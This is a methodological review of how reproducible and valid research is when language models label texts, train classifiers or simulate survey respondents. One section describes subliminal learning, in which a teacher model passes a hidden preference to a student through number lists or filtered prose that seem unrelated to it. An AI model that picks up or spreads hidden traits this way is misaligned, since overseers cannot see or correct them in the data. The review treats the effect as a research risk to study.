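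Sampaio's conclusion that replication has become impossible in principle is too strong for a pipeline that requests a dated snapshot through a provider's programming interface (API) instead of the chat website. OpenAI's API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, for example, whereas none of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used. But using the API doesn't remove all doubt about which model answered. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that showed in its responses how it had routed a request, or that let outsiders verify that the model serving a request was the one it had evaluated. Routing can also go wrong by accident, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

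### Withdrawn models

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports a search that found 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI promised to give approved researchers access for a limited time. It recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but that didn't help anyone check the published results, because a result that failed to appear with GPT-3.5 could mean either that the original paper was wrong or that the two models differed.

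Providers have kept some versions for longer since the Codex announcement, when OpenAI maintained snapshots for only three months. In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could still query the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Retirement dates can also differ between sellers of the same model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. Cohere's command-r-03-2024 dates from March 2024, judging by its name. Cohere withdrew it in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. Even so, a working life of about two years is short for research, because a study can take that long to get from labelling to print.

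Human coders also become unavailable, but a researcher can train new ones with the same codebook. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that researchers have no equivalent way to replace a withdrawn model, because its successor is not guaranteed to label texts in the same way.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced the results of none. Missing code or vague instructions can also stop a replication, so these counts do not measure the effect of model changes alone.

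### Why a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Suppose the provider neither updates nor withdraws the model. The answers can still vary, partly by design. For each token it could write next, a language model computes a score, z. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, and then draws a token at random using those probabilities. If "neutral" scores 2.0, "negative" scores 1.9 and no other token is in contention, the model writes "neutral" 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at 0.1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software just takes the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, and the same request ought to get the same answer every time.

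A language model's scores can change slightly between runs because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. Language models work with more digits, but they add up a huge number of terms to produce each score.

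A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total, so rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes, a cause that Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified in 2025. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The software adds numbers in an order that suits the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The same speech can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours.

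The scores usually differ only in their last digits, which has no effect on the answer. But if the two highest scores are almost equal, a small difference can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model might then write "negative" where it previously wrote "neutral", for example. In a longer answer, each word depends on the words before it, so one early change can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different label.

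These reversals tend to occur on texts that are hard for the model to classify, but they needn't affect an estimate much. Suppose a model labels two groups of 5,000 texts twice, and 2% of the labels (100 in each group) change between runs, with each change equally likely to go either way. The reported gap between the groups would typically move by about 0.3 percentage points, well below its usual standard error of 0.8 points. In that case, variation between runs is a much smaller problem than the errors that appear in every run.

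A researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own server can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives the same result whatever else is in the batch. The software ran about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. She must also keep the hardware and numerical precision the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines how results vary across 12 hardware and software set-ups, even when the model always takes the highest-scoring token.

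### Variation by hour and weekday

Variation between runs is more serious if it follows a pattern. In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed GPT-4o snapshot the same multiple-choice physics task every three hours for about three months, collecting ten answers each time. They found a daily rhythm that differed between days of the week and accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores.

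Another version of the paper, *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), reports an average accuracy of 63%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. The model ran at a temperature of 1, so chance alone would make averages of ten answers vary by about 8 points. If the daily and weekly rhythm explains 20% of the variance and chance explains the rest, the rhythm typically moved accuracy by about 4 points in either direction.

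The rhythm suggests that server load may be involved, but it is unclear why rounding differences would make answers better at some hours than at others. Chauvin and colleagues flagged no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025, which is consistent with the finding because they compared one 24-hour period with the next, and that averages out a daily rhythm.

One physics task is weak evidence about labelling. But if the pattern also occurs in labelling, a researcher who labels one party's speeches in the morning and the other's at night could mistake an effect of the time of day for a difference between the parties. She can easily avoid this by sending the speeches in random order.

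### The argument over proprietary models

Several researchers conclude that social scientists should stop using proprietary models by default. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise starting with a small, open model because researchers can store and share its parameters, whereas a company has no scientific reason to keep an old product available. They also cite Ollion and colleagues for evidence that OpenAI's models may change even within a version. The political scientist Arthur Spirling objects that outsiders can't inspect proprietary models or find out which documents they were trained on, according to a summary of his views in ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) make the case against proprietary models in psychology in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency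 and reproducibility*, and call for open models and standard reporting.

The main reply is that if a proprietary model labels a researcher's texts more accurately, choosing a weaker model just because others can rerun it may make her estimate worse. Michaelov and colleagues respond that reported performance is not a good enough reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders can't reliably compare such models with others. Their argument is strongest for research about language models themselves, where a finding is supposed to hold the next time someone uses the model. A researcher labelling speeches needs good labels only once. She can compare the models on a human-labelled sample of her own speeches, and the labels she saves won't change when the provider updates the model.

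The loss in accuracy from using an open-weight model may also be small. Cheng and colleagues tested models on nine labelling tasks from management research. Whenever a proprietary model did best, they found at least one open-weight model whose performance was not detectably different. However, they suggest checking samples of only 100 to 200 documents. If two models disagree on a fifth of 200 yes-or-no labels, a test of that size would miss a real 5-point difference in accuracy more often than not. Two equally accurate models can also give different estimates, so a researcher who wants a backup model should rerun her regression with its labels.

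Cost and ease of use are further reasons to choose a proprietary model. Anyone can pay to send texts to one, while running a large open-weight model takes expertise and expensive hardware. At 32 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 280 gigabytes of memory. Quantising it to 4 bits reduces this to 35 gigabytes, but can change some of its answers. Michaelov and colleagues suggest using a low-cost hosting service instead. Chauvin and colleagues found 34 suspected changes on such services, which casts doubt on Michaelov and colleagues' claim that they resolve the problem of changing versions. For a small project, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* notes that labelling by hand may be cheaper than using any language model.

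*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* argues that the problem is old. Economists already use proprietary software and online services they can't inspect, and when they label data with such a service, they can save the labels. Others can then repeat the regression after the model is gone, but they can't test whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the result, or apply the same measure to next year's speeches. With a stored open-weight model, they can do both.

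### Repeatable labels can still be wrong

Storing an open-weight model keeps it available, but doesn't make its labels correct. Other researchers could store Gemma-3-27B, the open-weight model that reversed the Russian television finding in Yang and Wang's reanalysis, and reproduce the reversal even if the model's labels were wrong. A proprietary model that is no longer available may have labelled every text correctly.

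*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) proposes a score for how consistently a model labels texts when the researcher rewords the prompt, but a high score does not mean the labels are correct.

Access to the model makes mistakes easier to investigate. Another researcher can run the stored copy on new texts, change one word of a speech to see whether the label changes, or look at the probabilities the model assigned when a label is doubtful. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, also publish the training data, so a researcher can check whether it includes her texts. But she still needs to know the right labels, so Stoltz and colleagues tell researchers to validate even an open model against texts from their own study that people have labelled.

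## Classifiers trained on a language model's labels

Some researchers use a large language model to label only a sample of their texts. They then train a small classifier on those labels and use it to label the full collection, mainly to save money. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, estimate that labelling 6.2 million tweets on four dimensions with GPT-4 would have cost nearly $9,000. They instead trained small models such as BERT, which has about 110 million parameters and is far cheaper to run.

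In a variant of this design, the language model also writes training texts. *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025) proposes that political scientists do this for categories with too few real examples. The model then influences the wording of the training data as well as the labels.

A researcher can store the classifier and rerun it after the language model is no longer available, but the classifier keeps whatever it learned from that model's labels. If a paper presents only the classifier and its validation score, readers can't tell that the result might depend on the model that produced the labels, such as GPT-4.

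### Which errors the classifier learns

*LLMaAA* (2023) uses a simple case to explain how a classifier can become more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. Suppose the language model labels a certain kind of text correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are random. Training adjusts the probability s that the classifier gives to the correct label, so as to minimise

−p log(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

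This is lowest when s = p. If p is 0.8, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. That is above one half, so it chooses the correct label every time, even though the language model was right only 80% of the time. But if p is 0.1 for a kind of text the classifier can recognise, it chooses the wrong label for that text every time.

Real classifiers only approximate this. A review, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), describes classifiers trained on 48,330 media-bias labels, each chosen by majority vote among three language models. The classifiers beat the individual language models on several measures. But language models' mistakes are often not random. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that Llama 3's errors tended to follow the relationships between categories, unlike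 errors that researchers inject at random.

In an invented example, a researcher compares hate speech in two groups of 5,000 posts each. Each group contains 1,000 hateful posts. A slang insult that never appears in harmless posts appears in 100 of the hateful posts in group 1 and 300 in group 2. The language model correctly labels only 10% of the posts with this insult, but 90% of the other hateful posts. It also wrongly labels a random 5% of the harmless posts as hateful.

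Posts with the insult are usually labelled "not hateful", so a classifier trained on a large sample of these labels learns to treat the word as harmless. The random errors have little effect on what it learns.

| Source of labels | Hateful posts, group 1 | Hateful posts, group 2 | False gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) | None | 100% |
| Language model | 1,020 (20.4%) | 860 (17.2%) | 3.2 points | 90.8% |
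| Classifier | 900 (18%) | 700 (14%) | 4 points | 96% |

The classifier makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the language model, but the false gap is wider. If the researcher had used a language model that labelled the insult correctly, the gap would have disappeared. So the choice of language model still determines the result, even though that model labelled only a sample.

More training labels would not help. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the classifier's expected error into two parts:

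error ≈ D(P, Pₛ) + E[D(Pₛ, P̂)]

Here P is the true probability of each label for a given text, Pₛ is the probability that the language model assigns it, P̂ is what the classifier learns, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second part shrinks as the training sample grows, but the first part stays the same because it depends only on the language model.

### Experiments on inherited errors

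Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, call the passing on of such errors "bias inheritance". They mostly prompted language models to write biased texts, mixed these with real ones, and trained the same models on the mixture. When biased texts made up 5% to 50% of the training data, Llama 3.1 became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, with a larger increase for men.

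GPT-4o-mini shifted the other way, recommending higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. Li and colleagues suggest that its earlier fairness training may be the reason. The GPT-4o-mini experiment also used far more data, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference. Both experiments show that biased training text can change a model's later decisions, but neither tested a small classifier trained on ordinary labels.

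Pangakis and Wolken tested that case on 14 social science tasks, using data from password-protected archives that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen. They trained BERT on 1,000 labels from either GPT-4 or people, and compared its predictions with human labels. The figures are medians across the tasks.

| Source of labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
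| BERT trained on human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The F1 scores are similar, but the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels, like GPT-4, tended to flag too many texts. In a task with exactly these median values, it would flag about 48% more texts than there were true cases, while the classifier trained on human labels would flag about 24% fewer. The two would give very different estimates of how common the category was.

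Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties and kept the 25,974 that a language model judged to be about immigration. Each model labelled every comment as hostile to immigrants or not, and human coders labelled 5,000 of them. They then trained four small models on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled.

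| Training labels | Number of labels | F1 of one of the small models, ModernGBERT | False alarms per missed case | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3,800 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 24,700 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | About 24,700 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 21–39% |

GPT-5.2's labels produced a better classifier than the human labels for three of the four small models, at about a tenth of the cost. Only one coder labeled each comment in the human training data, and coders often disagreed on this task, so the human labels were probably quite noisy.

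The choice of language model still mattered. Judging by the numbers of false alarms and missed cases, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels overstated the share of hostile comments by about 3 to 7 percentage points, and those trained on Qwen3.5's by about 9 to 12. The errors in the training labels also varied by subject. Qwen3.5 labeled comments about welfare and economic competition hostile 16 points more often than the human coders did, while GPT-5.2 was within a point of the coders. Both models labeled comments about border control hostile at least 49 points more often than the coders did. The classifiers may not have learned all of these differences by subject.

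A classifier might also repeat a language model's mistakes because the same texts are hard for both to classify. To test whether the mistakes came from the language model, researchers can compare the classifier with an identical one trained without the language model's output. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) makes this comparison with models that identify sprays of particles in physics data. In all 30 pairs of large and small models, the small model repeated more of the large model's mistakes when it was trained on that model's output than when it was not. When one large model wrongly accepted a background spray and another correctly rejected it, the small model was more likely to accept the spray if it had learned from the first. This is good evidence that errors pass from one model to another, although the data are not texts.

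The loss can be large when the language model labels poorly. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) trained small models to find names of people, places, chemicals and other things in text. Models trained on a language model's labels scored within about 3 F1 points of that language model on all four datasets. Training on clean labels instead raised their scores by 9 to 17 points.

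Inherited errors can also start with the prompt. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments, and instructed them to answer "No" when unsure whether a comment was hateful. The models labelled 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference based on human judgement. Pramanik and colleagues report that this bias carried over to more than 40 models trained on the labels, whatever their design.

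### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, the training data contained visible mistakes or biased text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

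Cloud and colleagues found that this largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, with the same parameters before the extra training. They also showed the effect in a small image-recognition network. A student that began with the teacher's initial parameters was trained to copy some of the teacher's outputs, other than its digit predictions, on images of random noise. It learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any during training. One explanation is that when two networks start out identical, training one to copy the other's outputs also moves its parameters towards the other's, which changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

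Later experiments mostly support the condition. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named cats 67.7% of the time after training on numbers from a copy of itself that preferred cats, up from 2.0% before. Qwen models of other sizes showed almost no increase after training on the same numbers. But a Llama model that had never named cats did so in a few percent of its answers after Feng and colleagues trained it on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, also found some transfer between model families, and larger datasets generally strengthened the trait.

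The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small addition to the model. Feng and colleagues partly disagree, because training all the parameters did pass on the preference when they used far more data. With about 26,000 lists, however, a student trained this way named cats only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA addition.

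An ordinary text classifier is therefore unlikely to acquire hidden traits in this way. BERT and GPT-4 have different base models, and researchers often train all of BERT's parameters on only a few thousand labels. The risk is greater if a researcher builds her classifier by fine-tuning the same Llama model that labelled or wrote the training data. Ordinary inheritance can still occur when the base models differ, because any classifier that can recognise the slang insult can learn the wrong label for it.

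Artificial training texts carry an additional risk, because a model's preferences can pass to models from other families through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues examined an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference for Catholicism answered everyday questions, and a filter removed answers that revealed the preference. Some of the remaining answers contained words such as "grace" and "reverence". A second model checked a sample and rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others.

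### Filtering and human labels

Researchers can filter the training data by removing labels to which the language model assigns low confidence. This removes some mistakes but leaves those made with high confidence, and Casanova and colleagues found that models often have high confidence when they apply the wrong definition. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a related method, which ignores labels to which the classifier assigns low confidence during training. It raised average F1 scores by only 0.8 to 2 points, a small part of the gap between the language model's labels and clean ones.

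Li and colleagues tested three other remedies: adding a warning that a text may be biased, hiding words that identify a group, and training the model to treat generated and real texts more alike. Each helped with some tasks and kinds of bias but not others.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones can work better if the researcher chooses the right texts. Suppose the training sample in the hate speech example has 1,000 posts, and 40 of them contain the slang insult. The language model labels about 4 of the 40 correctly, and the classifier needs more than 20 correct labels to learn that the word is hateful. If people relabel posts at random, they have to relabel about 450. If they relabel only posts with the insult, 18 are enough, but the researcher has to know which word is causing the problem.

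Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which texts people should relabel. They had a small Qwen model label party manifestos and trained RoBERTa, a classifier similar to BERT, on the labels. Its F1 score was 0.61, compared with 0.79 when they trained it on human labels. Having people relabel the texts with the most uncertain label probabilities raised the score only to 0.62. Relabeling the texts whose labels changed when the prompt contained different examples raised it to 0.78. The second method is promising, but it requires several model labels for every text and can't find mistakes that the model makes every time.

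### Testing the final classifier

The most important check is to compare the final classifier with human reference labels. Comparing it with more of the language model's labels only shows how well it imitates that model. In the hate speech example, the classifier agrees with the language model on 94% of posts in each group, but human labels would show that it finds 90% of the hateful posts in group 1 and only 70% in group 2. Checking only the language model against human labels isn't enough either, because the classifier can widen a gap between groups or add mistakes of its own.

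The researcher should draw the test sample from the full collection and report results separately for the groups she compares. In *NepPlural* (2026), a study of Nepali comments about migration, a language model labelled comments in batches. Both these labels and the classifiers trained on them did worst on comments that mixed languages. Such comments may also be harder for any small classifier, but whatever the cause, a study comparing mixed-language comments with others could find a false difference.

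Human labels used in training can't also serve as an independent test, so a researcher with few of them has to decide how to divide them. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite evidence that a small set of clean labels improves a classifier more when used for training than when used to choose between models. But if she keeps no labels for testing, she can't tell whether the training worked, and she has no sample for correcting her final estimate.

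Researchers should also train the classifier more than once. When Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa five times on the Qwen model's manifesto labels, only 30% of its predictions were the same in all five runs, compared with 82% when they trained it on human labels. Researchers also shouldn't limit human checking to low-confidence predictions. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the language models' labels made more of their mistakes with high confidence, so such a check would have missed many of them.

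## Surveys answered by simulated respondents

In silicon sampling, a language model answers a survey in place of people. The researcher describes a person in the prompt, asks the model to answer as that person would, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. She then analyses the answers as an ordinary survey. Researchers often have no comparable way to check these answers as they do with a classifier trained on a model's labels, where people can read the texts behind it. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home of each person in a real American survey, and asked which of 17 kinds of music such a person would like.

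Two women of the same age, race and income can disagree about opera, so a simulated respondent with their description has no single correct answer to give. A researcher can judge the simulated answers only by comparing them with those of many real people. Without real answers, all of her evidence comes from the model. A researcher who uses a model to label speeches or posts at least has texts that the model didn't produce.

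### The first tests

Lisa Argyle and colleagues brought the method to wide attention with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. As Ma and colleagues recount, the simulated voters chose Mitt Romney in 2012 with an average probability of 0.391, compared with 0.404 in the ANES. The simulated answers also roughly matched how attitudes varied between groups.

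Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* and got much less encouraging results. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but that is a loose standard. If people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, an average that is 20 points off would meet it. The simulated answers to some questions varied far less than real ones, and regressions of the ratings on people's characteristics often led to different conclusions than the real data did. The answers also changed with the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt produced different answers over time, as can happen when a provider updates a model.

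Argyle and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2023 study, point out in their 2025 guidelines that the first study focused on averages and relationships and the second on spread. This only partly reconciles the two studies, because both examined how attitudes relate to people's characteristics. Differences in the questions asked may explain more of the disagreement, since a person's politics predict a presidential vote unusually well.

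### Averages and differences between groups

Simulated averages are most accurate on familiar questions that divide people by party. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gives an error of about 4 percentage points for Donald Trump's overall approval rating, but more than 10 points within subgroups. The models did badly on new or less polarised questions. Verasight is a survey company with a commercial interest in the result, but it also tried to build the strongest simulation it could. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reached much the same conclusion.

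Musical taste is a harder test. Ma and colleagues simulated each of 9,249 respondents 60 times, using three models. The table shows the percentage who liked each kind of music.

| Music | Real respondents | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 61 | 45 |
| Jazz | 28 | 65 | 57 | 32 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
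| Average of all 17 kinds | 24 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

The choice of model matters a lot for jazz, where a researcher who used Claude would have come close to the real figure. For classic rock, the models nearly agree, and all are about 45 points too high. All three also rank folk above jazz, although more of the real respondents liked jazz than folk.

The simulated differences between groups were often stereotyped. Among real respondents with otherwise similar characteristics, women were about 11 points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, and the simulations widened that gap by roughly 45 points. Women were also about 5 points more likely to enjoy country music, but that difference almost disappeared in the simulations.

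### Spread and correlations

A survey can have the right percentages for every question and still contain people who don't exist, such as devout atheists. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compared whole sets of answers to 100 questions. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They then calculated

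coverage gap = d(real to nearest simulated) / d(real to nearest other real)

where each d is the 95th percentile of the distances. A second sample of real people scores about 1. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the American part of the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the ANES. Drawing every answer separately from the real percentages, with no attempt to make one person's answers fit together, gave lower scores of 1.16 and 1.25.

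The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the random draws used real answers that the models did not have. But when Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the real percentages, the scores still ranged from 1.13 to 1.23. The more powerful GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as the random draws on the ANES.

The models also failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B produced too many respondents with typical answers, while Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4-nano produced some simulated ANES respondents whose answers were unusually far from any real person's. A researcher looking for voters with unusual combinations of views would find too few with Llama, and with the other two models might find combinations that no real voter holds.

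Simulated respondents also reproduce the correlations between answers poorly. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one kind of music was associated with liking another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The link between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 in the simulations, while the link between blues and classic rock fell from 0.40 to 0.04. Across all 136 pairs, the real and simulated figures had a correlation of only 0.06. The simulated figures pool answers from the three models, so differences between models may have created some of the false links.

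*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested how much such results depend on the configuration. Cummins simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. He varied the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately. These choices produced 252 configurations across nine models.

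The real correlation between the scales was 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 people, chance alone might spread a couple of hundred estimates from about −0.1 to 0.5, so chance doesn't explain the whole range. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00.

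Cummins also repeated part of the 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 filled in one missing answer at a time for real ANES respondents. In the original study, the pattern of associations between simulated answers correlated at 0.72 with the real pattern. With newer models, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 53 usable configurations. Another 13 configurations gave no usable result, in some cases because the model refused to guess a person's race, age or gender. The best configuration in this test had been among the worse ones for the two psychological scales, so good performance in one study was a poor predictor of performance in another.

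### Treatment effects

In a simulated experiment, the researcher shows half of the simulated people a message and compares their answers with those of the rest. The direction of the effect is often right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at about 0.85 with the real ones, though they were generally too large. The paper also covers a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but, depending on the model, they also found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that the effect was real.

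Older and smaller models can fail where others succeed. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked two models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 and GPT-3.5's at 0.07, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reproduced seven results, and one with 7 billion reproduced three.

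*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models on an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some participants saw an AI-generated verdict on each headline.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation linked to seeing the verdicts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
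| Extra points for headlines that favoured the person's own side over the other side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0 |

The verdicts raised ratings in all three models' answers, as they did in people's. The share of variation the verdicts explained was more than 50 times as large for Llama as for people, although part of this gap may arise because Llama's answers varied too little in other ways, which increases the share explained by any effect. Llama's answers also showed no political bias, so a researcher using it would have missed one of the experiment's main findings. GPT-5.2 did well on both measures, but this is a single experiment.

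Language models can predict people's survey answers fairly well and still misestimate the effect of a treatment on those answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a trial of 11 messages about climate change. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data. The models' typical errors were 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. As with labelling errors, errors in simulated answers distort the estimated effect only if they differ between the treated and control groups.

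Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best predicted individual answers, as a researcher without experimental results would. For all three models, this was the prompt that added examples from similar real people. But it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The error in Claude's estimates of effects on climate action rose from 8 points to 44.

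### Why simulated people are too alike

One suspected cause of the lack of variation in simulated answers is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of attempts. They also put the same survey question to the same simulated person 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed, though real people who fit the same description would disagree with one another.

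A model that always gives a group's most common answer can distort differences between groups even when the overall average is right. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men support a policy, and the model always gives the most common answer for the person's sex. All the simulated women support the policy and none of the simulated men do. With equal numbers of each, overall support is still 50%, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 100. If the real figures were 70% and 60%, all the simulated respondents would support the policy, and the gap would disappear.

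Jang and colleagues compared models before and after this training by asking them for answers in set proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy from each stage, the share was 24% before this training, 32% after training on example answers, 41% after training on preferences between answers, and 44% after a final stage. Preference training therefore seems to contribute, but it can't be the only cause, because a Mistral model that reportedly had none also got worse.

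*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) found that conventional prediction programs trained on the same Taiwanese election survey also produced low variation. Any program that gives its best guess for each person will tend to produce less variety than people do. The paper also found that the effects of safety training differed sharply between language model families.

Uneven coverage in the training data is another possible cause, because models may know more about groups that write more online. Wang (2026) cites evidence in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that models trained on human feedback are closest to wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. But Ma and colleagues found that the simulations of musical taste were slightly worse for white, richer and more educated respondents, so uneven coverage doesn't explain every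 failure.

Wang's own results suggest that the models relied on stereotypes. Two small models simulated European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries answering 42 questions. When the models weren't given the country's name, the simulated country averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the name raised this to 0.52, but adding more about each person brought no consistent improvement. The models barely predicted differences between people within a country. They seem to have applied one expectation to everyone from a country, which could come from the country's reputation as easily as from its people's measured attitudes. A simple average of neighbouring countries predicted a country's averages more accurately than either model did.

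### Uses that depend less on the model

Researchers have a good case for using simulated respondents when the results only help to plan a study of real people. A simulated pilot can reveal a confusing question or help a researcher choose among twenty versions of a message. The later experiment will show if the model was wrong about the chosen message, but nobody will learn that a rejected message would have worked. Trying more than one model and including a few of the rejected messages in the real experiment would reduce the risk of missing a good one.

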